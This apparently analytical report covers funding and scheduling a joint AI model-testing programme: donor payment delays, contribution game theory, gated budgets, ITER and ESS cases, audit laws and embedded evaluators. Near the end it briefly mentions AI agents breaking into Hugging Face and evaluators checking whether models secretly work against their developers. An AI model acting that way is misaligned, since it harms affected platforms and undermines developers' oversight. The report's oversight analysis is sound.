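Foundations usually have the money already, so their delays tend to come from grant conditions, such as a report on the first instalment. An American private foundation that funds a foreign organisation generally has to establish that the recipient is equivalent to an American charity or supervise the spending itself, and either option requires paperwork from both sides. Some of these delays are the programme's own fault. If its report is three months late, the payment will be late too, and the programme should not count that delay against the donor in its ledger.

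Conditions can also block each other. Suppose a foundation will pay only after a government has matched its grant, but the government wants to see the foundation's money first. Each is following its own rules, so neither pays. A manager can break this deadlock by getting them to sign on the same day. The deadlock is harder to break when either could pay first but each prefers to wait for the other.

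### When waiting is the better choice

*Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) studies partners who take turns paying into a project until they have covered its cost. The partners cannot sign enforceable contracts or get their money back. If each partner acts in its own interest at every turn, only one course of play is possible, and it is inefficient because the partners may leave a project unfinished even when its total benefit to them would have justified the cost.

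A funder may pay late or contribute less if it expects another funder to finish the job. Suppose two funders each value a shared testing facility at $7 million, but it is useless until complete, and each round of delay costs each of them 10% of its value. If the first funder expects the second to complete the facility next round, waiting is worth $6.3 million to the first, so it will pay at most $0.7 million to complete it now. A round earlier, the second funder knows this and has to decide whether to pay enough to reduce the outstanding balance to $0.7 million. Earlier payments don't affect either funder's decision because neither can recover that money.

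If we follow this reasoning back to the first payment, the two funders will pay at most $7 million in total, which is what the facility is worth to one of them alone. If it costs $10 million, neither makes even a first payment, although the finished facility would be worth $14 million to the two together. Both funders want it built and can afford their half, but each fears paying first and then having to pay the rest.

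Admati and Perry compare this with a "subscription game", in which each partner commits an amount but pays only if and when the commitments cover the whole project. The outcome is then efficient. In the example, each funder could commit $5 million and gain $2 million. Holding back would no longer shift the cost to the other funder, because neither would pay until the project was fully covered.

Marx and Matthews (2000) found a way for small payments to complete a project without such a contract. In their model, every partner can pay in each round and sees the running total. *Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2007) explains the theory with a three-player game. Each player starts with six chips worth 10 cents apiece. A chip in the group account pays 5 cents to every player, including the one who gave it, so giving costs the individual money but benefits the group. Completing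 the project takes 12 chips and adds a jump of 10 cents to each player's benefit, so each receives 70 cents from the account instead of 60.

Let *b* be the jump in a player's return when the project is completed, and *λ* the share of each chip that returns to its giver. A final payment of *x* chips returns *b* + *λx*, so it is worthwhile only if *x* is no more than *b*/(1 − *λ*). Here *b* is one chip and *λ* is a half, so a player would pay at most two chips to finish the project. Three players who each give two chips reach only six of the twelve they need, so with a single round of payments, a self-interested player gives nothing.

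With four rounds, each player can give one chip per round and stop for good if the total falls behind. A player who follows this plan ends with 90 cents, while one who stops paying in the first, second, third or fourth round ends with 70, 75, 80 or 85 cents respectively. Paying is better in every round because each payment is smaller than what the player would lose if the others stopped.

The theory depends on the jump at completion. In the last round, a player gives up 10 cents and raises the payment from the group account from 55 cents to 70. Without the jump, the payment would rise only to 60, so the last chip would cost more than it returned and nobody would contribute it. Players would foresee this in the third round and hold back then too, and the same reasoning would stop contributions in every earlier round. A shared testing facility can have such a jump, since secure computers without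 staff, or staff without access to the models, are of little use. A grant programme has almost no jump, because its twentieth project is worth about as much as its nineteenth.

The players also need to see whether the others have paid. If receipts are secret, nobody can respond to a missed instalment, so the threat to stop paying doesn't deter anyone from missing one. Patience matters when a project takes years, because a government that expects to lose office before the facility opens has less to gain from completing it. The players also have to settle on a schedule, because even when completion is possible, paying nothing remains a stable outcome if everyone expects the others to give nothing.

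The two theories disagree about gradual payment partly because they assume different timing. In Admati and Perry's model, partners take turns, so someone always has to go first, while in Marx and Matthews's model they can all pay in each round. This is an argument for giving a programme's donors one common payment date rather than having each donor wait for the previous one to pay.

Duffy and colleagues tested the three-player game on 240 people in Pittsburgh, each of whom played it 15 times with changing partners. When there was a jump and only one round, none of 300 groups reached 12 chips, and groups contributed 3.0 chips on average. Allowing instalments over four rounds raised the average to 6.5 chips, but only 38 of 300 groups reached 12. The four-round average also fell with experience, to 5.0 chips in the last five games.

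The reasons for the improvement are less clear than the theory suggests. Groups with four rounds and no jump also gave more, 5.2 chips against 2.7 in a single round, though the theory predicted they would give nothing. In the game with a jump, players contributed 38% of the time after the others in their group had contributed, and 14% of the time after the others had not. This looks like trust building up step by step, as the economist Thomas Schelling proposed in 1960. Yet when Duffy and colleagues hid the running total in a version without the jump, people gave about as much as when they could see it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that splitting a contribution into instalments works than it is for any one explanation of why.

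### Two experiments with pledges

Those players never announced what they would pay. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) added announcements. They were interested in the Paris Agreement, under which countries choose their own climate pledges and then review one another's progress. A joint AI programme that publishes its donors' pledges and reports on them every year works in much the same way.

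The experiment put 195 students in Magdeburg into 39 groups of five. Each student had five chips worth €0.10 and fifteen worth €1, and every chip given to the group paid €0.05 to each member. If the group gave 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Above 50, the risk of that loss fell steadily to zero at 100 chips, which was everything the group had. Each €1 chip beyond the fiftieth brought its giver about €0.45 in expected benefit and the whole group €2.25. Each student was therefore better off keeping the chip, even though everyone was better off if all paid.

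The groups first chose a target, then each member pledged an amount and paid in two stages. Everyone could see all the figures, and neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, members also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6. They did this after the pledges, between the two payments or at the end, depending on the version.

In every version, the average pledge was below the target and the average payment was below the pledge. Students who knew that grading would come after the pledges or at the end proposed targets about 13 chips higher than the 79 chips proposed without grading. Only grading at the end noticeably raised payments, which were 19% higher than without grading. This cut the average risk of the €20 loss from 84% to 62%, but the result was on the borderline of statistical significance.

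Students who pledged little almost always paid little, while those who pledged a lot sometimes paid a lot and sometimes very little. Early payments were a better guide than pledges. Members of the 11 most successful groups paid 12.6 chips on average in the first stage, compared with 5.8 in the six groups certain to lose the €20. The failed groups also had more members who gave five chips or fewer at that stage, and when others saw these small payments, they reduced their own.

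The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment already had their chips, so no parliament, board or exchange rate could delay their contributions, and any shortfall came from their own choices. The experiment is therefore good evidence that contributions can fall short of pledges without an administrative cause, and that publicity alone may not close the gap. It can't show how large the gap would be between governments. The students were anonymous and played for real money only once, whereas finance ministries deal with each other for decades and may want to protect their reputation. But the students could compare contributions exactly, while real donors give cash, computing power and staff time, which makes it easier for a donor to claim that it has done its share. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review does harm and recommend combining it with other measures.

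People may also pledge because saying no is unpleasant. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021), in *The Pledging Puzzle*, asked 512 people at a university laboratory in San Diego to give $5 to GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash in poor countries. One group could give at once or refuse. Another could only promise to give a week later, and a third could choose between the two. The researchers told participants that they would ask again the following week, so participants knew they could revoke the promise.

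| Choice offered | Gave at once | Promised | Broke the promise | Gave in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give now or refuse | 30.9% | Not offered | Not applicable | 30.9% |
| Promise or refuse | Not offered | 65.5% | 46.9% | 34.8% |
| Give now, promise or refuse | 21.3% | 48.2% | 70.8% | 35.4% |

The last two columns leave out people who received a thank-you note. In the second group, a fundraiser who counted promises would have expected nearly twice as many gifts as arrived. Allowing promises more than doubled the number of people who agreed at first, but the rise in actual gifts was too small to distinguish from chance.

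People who promised to donate later when they could have paid at once were the least likely to keep their promise. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia explain this by self-selection: committed donors pay immediately, and many of the others promise in order to put off an awkward refusal. In this group, a thank-you email on the day of the promise reduced broken promises from 70.8% to 47.9%. The email made little difference in the group that had no way to pay at once, which still included the committed donors. Among those who could have paid at once, people who got the email also reported feeling more pressure to donate, so it may have worked by making backing out more uncomfortable.

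A manager can test whether a donor is ready to pay by asking for a small first instalment when the donor signs. If a company has the cash and its board's approval but still wants to pay everything later, that is a warning sign that it may pay late or not in full. The same answer from a government may mean only that its parliament hasn't voted yet, so the test works only on donors who already have the authority to pay.

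A $5 gift is otherwise a poor model for a public budget. The participants were spending their own money and had a week to reconsider, whereas a minister commits taxpayers' money that a successor may have to find. The experiment shows that pledges can attract people who are unlikely to pay, but its 70.8% figure does not estimate how many summit pledges will fail. A thank-you letter also would not help a treasury official who has no appropriation. In earlier experiments, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia found that many donors wanted flexibility rather than a way to bind themselves. If institutions are similar, some will resist signing a contribution agreement because it would bind them.

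### Telling the causes apart

The manager's best first step is to check whether the donor has authority to pay. A missing appropriation or board approval is enough to explain the delay without suspecting tactics. If the donor has authority and the programme has met its own obligations, the timing of payments helps identify the cause. A donor with a slow finance department will pay late whatever other donors do, while one that is waiting for others tends to ask who has paid and to pay soon after they do.

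Unwillingness and inability to pay can overlap. A finance ministry may leave a pledge out of its budget because other donors have not paid, and then truthfully report that it has no money for the pledge. The signs below can therefore suggest what to ask a donor, but they do not prove a motive.

| Observable sign | Likely cause | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A government confirms its pledge, but the sum is in no budget | Missing appropriation | Leave the money out of spending plans until the vote, and set the due date after it |
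| Payments stop after an election | Change of policy | Earlier instalments, a binding multi-year agreement, donors with different political calendars |
| The office that made the pledge has closed or merged | Agency closure or company restructuring | An agreement that binds the government or parent company |
| The donor has paid in full, but the programme is short in its own currency | Exchange rate | A reserve, or costs in the donor's currency |
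| A company postpones payment while cutting other voluntary spending | Market conditions or board discretion | A signed agreement with smaller, earlier instalments |
| A foundation has the money and keeps asking for documents | Unmet grant condition | Deliver the report, then negotiate simpler conditions |
| A donor with authority to pay asks who else has paid | Waiting for others | A threshold pledge, or a common payment date with published receipts |
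| Several donors reduce their payments after one has missed a date | Loss of confidence in the others, or a shared budget squeeze | Bridge the missing sum quickly, and ask each donor which it is |
| A donor makes a large public pledge, has the money and declines even a small first payment | A pledge made to avoid refusing | Count it as zero until the first payment arrives |

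## Ordering the spending when income is uncertain

While a contribution is late, the programme's manager has to decide which work to start without it. A manager who starts too much may have to dismiss staff if the money doesn't arrive, while one who starts too little may lose good candidates and months of testing over a payment that was only a few weeks away. The manager can limit both losses by deciding early which work the most certain funding will pay for, and what to cut if the rest does not come.

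### How a late payment delays testing

When a payment is late, testing can be delayed by even longer. Suppose a programme finds an engineer who could start on March 1 and be testing models by May, after two months of training. The contribution that would pay the salary arrives six months late, on September 1, and by then the engineer has taken another job. If a new search takes four months, the replacement starts in January and begins testing in March, ten months later than planned.

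Evaluators are likely to have other offers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Evaluation bodies don't seem to publish how many candidates they lose while waiting for money, so the size of the problem is unknown.

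A programme can lose computing capacity in a similar way. A provider usually wants a deposit or a signed order before it reserves capacity, and without one it can sell that capacity to another customer. Donated computing credits may expire before the programme has hired anyone to use them.

The most serious loss is a test that finishes after the company has released the model, because its findings can still help the company repair its safeguards but cannot affect the decision to release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public, fearing it could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. The UK institute had access to the model and published its findings six days later, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. It could work that fast only because it already had about 100 employees and an arrangement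 with the company. A programme that began recruiting on the day of the announcement would have had nothing to publish for months.

### Matching the core to the firmest money

Suppose five contributors pledge $40 million a year for five years to a joint testing programme. That is four times what the American centre receives and about half the UK institute's annual budget, which is about £66 million according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Of the $40 million, $3 million is computing, as valued by the donor. The other $37 million is cash, all of which the programme plans to spend each year.

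The manager first lists the core costs, which are those the programme needs to examine one model from start to finish and publish the result. Here the core comes to $15 million a year, which covers a small team of evaluators and engineers, a secure facility, the upkeep of the test sets, and financial and legal staff. The remaining $22 million is for a second stage: $12 million for specialist teams on cyber and biological risks, and $10 million in one-year grants to outside evaluators, who will use the systems the specialist teams build.

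The core has to fit within the income that the programme can rely on. Managers may want to protect favourite projects by putting them in the core, but this makes the whole programme more fragile.

To estimate income, the manager ranks contributions by how firm they are. Cash in the account ranks highest, followed by signed agreements with an appropriation or board approval behind them, signed agreements that still need approval, and pledges without a signed agreement. A donor's contribution can move up or down the list depending on what share of its past pledges it paid.

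| Contributor | Cash a year | What the manager knows at the launch | Use in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation E | $4m | Signed agreement, money already set aside | Core |
| Government B | $8m | Signed agreement, sum in this year's budget | Core |
| Company D | $3m, plus computing | Signed agreement with board approval | Core |
| Company C | $10m | Signed agreement, but management can end it each year | Second stage |
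| Government A | $12m | Announcement by a minister, no parliamentary vote | Second stage |

The ranking matters because the sums at different levels can differ widely. The American centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. In July, according to FedScoop, the House bill to give it a basis in law provided for $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million. Of these sums, the centre's director could responsibly have relied on only the $10 million to hire permanent staff.

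B, D and E together provide exactly the $15 million the core needs, so it can start. This leaves no margin, and B supplies more than half of the money. The manager can accept that risk in year 1 if C's $10 million arrives, since it will be in the account and could replace a missing payment. If the firm money had come to only $12 million, the programme would have needed a smaller core or another signed agreement before launch.

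### Spending that the programme can undo

Some spending is easy to stop. A programme loses little by letting a one-year grant end or cancelling a monthly order for computing. A ten-year lease on a secure building commits it for much longer. Staff contracts look fairly flexible because they have notice periods, but a team that has learned to test models together is hard to rebuild once its members have left.

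How confident the manager needs to be before starting work depends on what it would cost to stop. Let *p* be the probability that the contribution arrives in time, *w* the value of the work that the programme would lose by waiting for it, and *s* the loss from having started if it does not arrive. Starting early is worthwhile if

*p* × *w* > (1 − *p*) × *s*, which is the same as *p* > *s*/(*s* + *w*).

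If a failed start would cost twice as much as waiting, the manager should be more than two-thirds sure of the money before starting. If it would cost a quarter as much, a chance above one in five is enough. The programme can therefore advertise posts and interview candidates for the second stage long before A pays, provided it tells them that the jobs depend on funding. It should not sign the long lease yet. Renting a room by the year costs more per month, but the extra is probably worth paying until A's parliament has voted.

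### Gates and the order of cuts

A gate is a rule that lets a stage of work start only when the programme has received a stated amount. In the example, the second stage starts when the account holds enough to cover the year's core costs plus $22 million, the cost of running that stage for a full year.

In July 2026 the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open-source AI, set three fundraising targets for its new Open Source AI Fund: $5 million by September, $25 million by the end of the year and $100 million in the long term. These targets would become spending gates only if the fund also announced which work it will start at $5 million and which has to wait for $25 million.

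Contributors should also agree on an order of cuts before anyone knows whose pledges will fall short, because afterwards each will have a project to defend. In the example, the programme cuts the grants first, because it can let them end without breaking a contract. It cuts the specialist teams next and the core last.

Some work loses its purpose when a partner leaves, and the order of cuts should reflect that. The US Senate voted in January 2026 to cut funding for Mars Sample Return, a mission to which the European Space Agency was contributing an orbiter. In answer to a question about a funding shortfall, the agency's director of exploration later said that member states had asked it to cancel the orbiter, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Member States Call for Cancellation of Earth Return Orbiter*. With a rule agreed at the outset, the agency would have known what to do with the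 orbiter as soon as the Americans withdrew.

### Five years with two unreliable contributors

Suppose A pays nothing in year 1 and $12 million in each later year, C stops paying after year 2, and the others always pay on time. All payments arrive on January 1. The programme receives $143 million of the $185 million in cash it expected, a conversion rate of 77%.

| Year | Cash received | Total shortfall if the programme spends $37m every year | Spending under the gated plan | Left in the account under the gated plan |
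|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25m | $12m | $15m | $10m |
| 2 | $37m | $12m | $37m | $10m |
| 3 | $27m | $22m | $37m | $0 |
| 4 | $27m | $32m | $27m | $0 |
| 5 | $27m | $42m | $27m | $0 |

A programme that spends at the full rate from the start uses up its $25 million in the first days of September. Cutting spending in July would be too late to fund the core through the end of the year. By then the programme has spent $18.5 million, and the remaining $6.5 million is less than the $7.5 million the core still needs, even if every second-stage employee left at once without compensation. A loan could cover year 1, but the programme would have to repay the $12 million it borrowed a year later, and its shortfall would grow by another $10 million a year once C stopped paying.

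Under the gated plan, the core runs throughout year 1 and C's $10 million stays in the account. In January of year 2, A's first $12 million brings the money for the second stage to exactly $22 million, and the gate opens. C's second payment carries over to year 3 and, together with A's $12 million, again pays for the full second stage. In year 4 only $12 million remains above the core, so the programme keeps the specialist teams and stops the grants.

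The programme would spend $143 million in total whether it followed the gated plan or spent each year's receipts as they came, but under the gated plan grantees get warning before their grants end. When C's payment fails to arrive in January of year 3, the money carried over keeps the grants going until December, so grantees have almost a year to find other income. If the programme had spent its receipts as they came, it would have had to end the grants at once.

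A rigid gate that let the second stage run only with the full $22 million would force the programme to close the stage in year 4, save A's $12 million and reopen it in year 5 with $24 million. The programme would dismiss its specialists and try to hire them back a year later. It should therefore use a gate only to determine when a stage starts. If money falls short after that, it should shrink the stage by following the order of cuts.

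The drawback of the gated plan is that the programme has no specialist teams in year 1, so it cannot test that year's new models in depth for cyber or biological risks. This gap lasts longer if hiring for the second stage begins only when the gate opens, which is a good reason to interview candidates beforehand.

Much of this loss comes from A's missing payment, which would have left the second stage short of money under any plan. By waiting, the manager gave up the option of starting that stage with C's $10 million, enough to run it for about five and a half months. If A had paid by mid-June, an early start would have gained the programme those months. Suppose the manager values them at $10 million and puts the loss from a failed start, including severance pay, at $15 million. Starting early is then worthwhile only if the chance of A paying in time is above 60%, an estimate that is hard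 to justify when parliament has not voted.

A manager who thinks year 1 matters more than year 3 could divide the second stage further and use C's money to start one specialist team immediately. Spending in the first three years would then be $25 million, $37 million and $27 million, so the programme would have no money carried over when C stopped paying.

### Deferred work and lost staff at ITER

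The gated plan assumes that a programme can postpone work without much damage. The members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, are now making a similar assumption. Europe covers almost half of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States share the rest equally. All the members contribute partly in cash and partly in components.

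In June 2026 the ITER Council, on which the members sit, agreed to plan for a shortfall of about €170 million a year, roughly 20% of annual income, because several members were expected to pay less cash from 2026 to 2028. The figures come from Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), a letter from three staff unions that quotes internal messages. The unions oppose the resulting job cuts, so the letter gives one side of a dispute.

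The Council's equipment plan resembles a ranking of what to cut first. It postpones work on about twenty systems, mainly where a delay would not hold up the start of research, and honours existing commitments. The organisation hopes to catch up when cash flow improves, possibly before 2029. The deferrals should save about €200 million by the end of 2028, but the expected gap for 2027 and 2028 alone is €340 million. The organisation presumably counts on other savings, or on cash it already has, to cover most of the difference.

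It also planned to cut 6–8% of staff positions. It had 1,092 employees at the end of 2025 (ITER Organization, 2026), so this would be about 65 to 87 people. The Director-General wanted to be able to resume the postponed work quickly. The unions object that resuming the work will not bring back the expertise, because the organisation dismissed experienced people without naming successors or arranging a handover. They also report that the next Director-General, whom the members expect to appoint at the end of 2027, will decide whether to resume the work.

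The unions have an interest in saving the jobs, but their argument is convincing where the dismissed staff knew things nobody had written down. It applies at least as strongly to a testing programme, whose most valuable asset may be a few people who know how the tests work and why earlier versions failed. If it postpones work, the programme should keep at least one person who could restart it, and count that salary as a core cost.

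The United States is one ITER member that has stopped paying cash. It paid $56 million for fiscal 2025 and nothing for 2026, and the administration requested nothing for 2027, according to the US Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Another $703 million is left to later years. Congress did vote about $171 million for ITER in 2026, but all of it was for components that the United States supplies itself. A member's total contribution can therefore be large even when it pays nothing into the common account, which funds the staff. A joint AI programme faces the same risk if donors replace cash with computing.

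The American record also gave some warning. The United States had cut its annual contribution from $105 million to $50 million in 2017 and from $120 million to $63 million in 2018, according to Space Daily's *Nuclear fusion project faces delay over US budget cuts*. A manager who ranked ITER's members by past payments would have been reluctant to rely on American money for core salaries.

Outsiders could not have learned of the new shortfall from the Council's press releases. ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025) described a project somewhat ahead of schedule and spending less than planned. ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026), released after the June meeting, again praised progress and did not mention the shortfall or the job cuts. A project can be on schedule and still be about to run out of money, so a contributor that wants early warning needs the cash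 forecast.

ITER was already far behind its original timetable. The 2024 plan put the start of research in 2034 and added €5 billion to the cost, according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. The US Department of Energy attributes the new plan to the pandemic, late deliveries of components that nobody had built before, and problems with materials and quality. Some of those components were members' contributions in kind, but it is not possible to say how much of the €5 billion was due to late contributions.

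Delay has been expensive at the European Spallation Source (ESS), a neutron research facility that 13 countries are building in Lund, Sweden. In December 2021 its council accepted a two-year delay, from late 2025 to late 2027, at an extra cost of about €550 million (ESS, 2021). The causes included technical problems and late deliveries from partners during the pandemic. Nearly three-quarters of the extra cost, about €400 million, was for running the organisation during the added years, 2026 and 2027. Similarly, if the testing programme in the example needed a sixth year to finish work postponed from the first, it would have to find another $15 million for the core before paying for any of that work.

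ESS started its new plan on January 1, 2022 without a gate, while its members were still discussing who would pay. A document from that March includes the question "Who will pay for the gap?" and describes a preliminary formula. ESS explained that the question was difficult because the host countries were paying 49% of construction but were due to pay only 15% of steady operations, and the extra years fell between the two. By the end of 2022, all 13 members had confirmed their shares, subject to ratification at home, according to ESS's *Council confirms important step towards funding of the additional costs*.

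Going ahead without the money was defensible at ESS because the buildings were nearly complete, so waiting would have been expensive, and the members had already invested too much to leave easily. Neither condition holds for a new AI programme in its first year. The programme can still learn from the argument over shares at ESS by stating in each contribution agreement who pays if the work takes longer than planned.

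### When a cautious plan puts contributors off

Holding money back can make it harder to raise more, because a contributor that sees a large balance may conclude that the programme doesn't need its next payment. Euratom, the European nuclear community and ITER's largest contributor, asked in November 2025 for disclosure of the project's unspent funds and financial buffers, according to Renouveau & Démocratie. Seven months later the Council was planning for a shortfall. The request shows that contributors notice unspent money, though there is no evidence that it led anyone to pay less.

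Company C has a similar reason to be unhappy in the example. It pays $10 million in year 1, but the programme spends none of it that year. When C leaves after year 2, the manager cannot rule out that the gate was part of the reason.

Publishing the gate at the launch would remove some of this risk. C would know before paying that its $10 million would be held until A paid its $12 million, and that the two sums together would start the specialist teams. The gate also gives A's minister a better argument for the finance ministry, because a payment of $12 million releases $22 million of work. In Marx and Matthews's theory, this kind of jump at completion makes a last payment worthwhile. The programme could also agree to spend C's money on a smaller project if A still hasn't paid after a fixed period.

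Results from the core should matter too, because they show contributors what their money has achieved before the second stage begins. The UK institute publishes its research, and in October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for it, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American centre's allocation has stayed flat. Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents for their recent models listed several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the American centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

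This comparison is weak evidence that results attract money. The UK institute's annual budget is more than eight times the American centre's, which helps it find more, and the British announcement came as public concern about AI and cyberattacks was growing. Still, a programme would probably reassure its contributors more by publishing one good test in its first year than by spending its balance quickly.

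The objection is strongest when the manager has set the gate too high. If $12 million would pay for specialist teams that could publish useful results without the grants, the manager has little reason to make them wait for $22 million. A gate should be no higher than the smallest amount that pays for a useful piece of work, plus the cost of ending it properly if the next payment fails.

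## Timing safety duties to the capacity of evaluators

A programme can use gates to hold back work until its money arrives, but the companies whose models it will test follow a different timetable. A law or a public promise may oblige them to submit a model when the programme lacks the staff and computing power to test it. The model is then held back, released untested or tested in a hurry. One of the parties usually prefers that outcome to a proper test on time, and may be able to cause the delay that leads to it.

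Evaluators already work in a hurry. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some had days rather than weeks to study a model before its release, and often shared a single connection to it with a cap on use. Tests are also becoming more expensive to build. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, said a harder cybersecurity test would require unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

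Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that outside researchers had six days on site to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the researchers themselves reported that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement was significantly worse than human researchers'.

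### Three orders of duty and capacity

Lawmakers can require companies to submit their models for evaluation from a fixed date, whether or not the evaluators are ready. The date helps evaluators raise money and hire, because they can show donors and investors that the work will come. If the evaluators are still not ready by then, a company that may not release an untested model loses from the delay and has good reason to help them. A company that may release it anyway, or can satisfy the law with a superficial audit, gains from the delay and can cause it by haggling over access, hiring away the evaluators' staff or paying its own contribution late.

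Another option is to build capacity first and legislate later. Evaluators can then practise on voluntary tests before anything depends on the results, and lawmakers find it easier to make an existing practice compulsory than to invent one. But this option sets no deadline. Companies gain from each delay and can cause one by arguing that the science is immature. A finance ministry that would rather not pay also gains, and can cause a delay just by keeping the evaluator's budget flat.

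Under the third order, the duty starts when an authority certifies that evaluators have enough staff, computing and access, so no company has to undergo a test that nobody can perform. However, anyone who can prevent the certificate can also prevent the duty. In the example of the testing programme, the firm contributions, which include Company D's $3 million, only just cover the core. If D also develops models, and the certificate requires a fully funded core, D can postpone testing for itself and its competitors by not paying. The authority could also delay the duty by not deciding. Evaluators have an interest in certification because it brings them work, so they should not certify themselves.

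### Dates in Illinois, California and the European Union

Illinois has imposed an audit duty without waiting for evaluators to build capacity, but it has given long notice. The legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the largest AI developers must retain an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Such standards barely exist for the safety of advanced AI, so someone also has to write them before 2028.

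The number of auditors Illinois will need depends on how thorough the audits are. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the audit as a check on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which an accounting firm with a few AI specialists might manage. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits that examine the models' risks and the measures against them, work that far fewer people can do.

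The law bars developers from delaying an audit by withholding information. They must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents they publish with deletions, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The penalties are a weaker safeguard. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. At that rate, a team of six working for four months would cost about $1 million in salaries alone, so the fine for avoiding a first audit might cost a developer no more than the audit itself.

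California is building capacity first. On September 9, 2026 the governor signed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess compliance with state law (CIO Dive). The register can screen auditors but doesn't train them. Neither California's main law on advanced AI nor New York's requires an independent audit. The 2025 version of AB 1405 required a way for auditors to enrol by January 1, 2027, according to LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session*, though the date in the signed law may differ. If the date is unchanged, the register will open a year before it is needed by Illinois developers, who could choose auditors from it.

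In the European Union, duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It is unclear how many people and how much computing power it has for this work, but it buys some expertise through its AI Office's contract with METR, which covers methods for assessing loss of control. METR also works with the UK institute and, since this autumn, inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Several authorities and companies may therefore be counting the same few people as part of their own capacity.

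### Embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would give similar access. These embedded evaluators would have roughly an employee's access, so they could follow a model through training and talk to the people who build it. No law required either promise. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way of funding them.

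Anthropic announced METR's access 33 days after the pledge, and OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators 65 days after it. The main source for the Anthropic terms is Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and the main source for the OpenAI terms is thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post that collects the announcements.

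| Company | Evaluator | Task | Team and length | Main limit | Who pays the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people, length not stated | No customer data, legally privileged papers or model architecture | METR, from its own funds |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Tests of models and safeguards | Not stated | Early stage, with less access than METR | Anthropic |
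| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Not stated | Needs approval to publish | Not traced |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people, four months | OpenAI chooses which staff they meet | Not traced |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Not stated | Narrower than METR had proposed | METR takes no payment |
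| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results on internal-only models | Not traced |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings | Not stated | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers | Not traced |

The terms for publishing evaluations have improved since the summer. In June, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before it could publish an evaluation (METR, 2026). Anthropic now cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

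These rights still leave the companies a good deal of control. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research appeared without some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. None of the four evaluators at OpenAI is checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments, thezvi points out, and they have far less access than employees do. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so they may still expand into what Altman promised.

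All four of OpenAI's evaluators existed before the pledge, so setting up new organisations does not explain the wait. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week there. OpenAI told CNBC that it had dismissed the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Even if Balesni's account is accurate, it does not prove that OpenAI was stalling, because a company with real trade secrets would also need time to agree on terms.

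Accenture, the evaluator with the most money behind it, has the weakest claim to independence. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it thinks money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term (AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). The two firms also have a joint business group that sells Claude-based services. The researchers' open letter on embedded evaluators asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they examine, and Accenture probably doesn't meet that condition.

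### The Paris call

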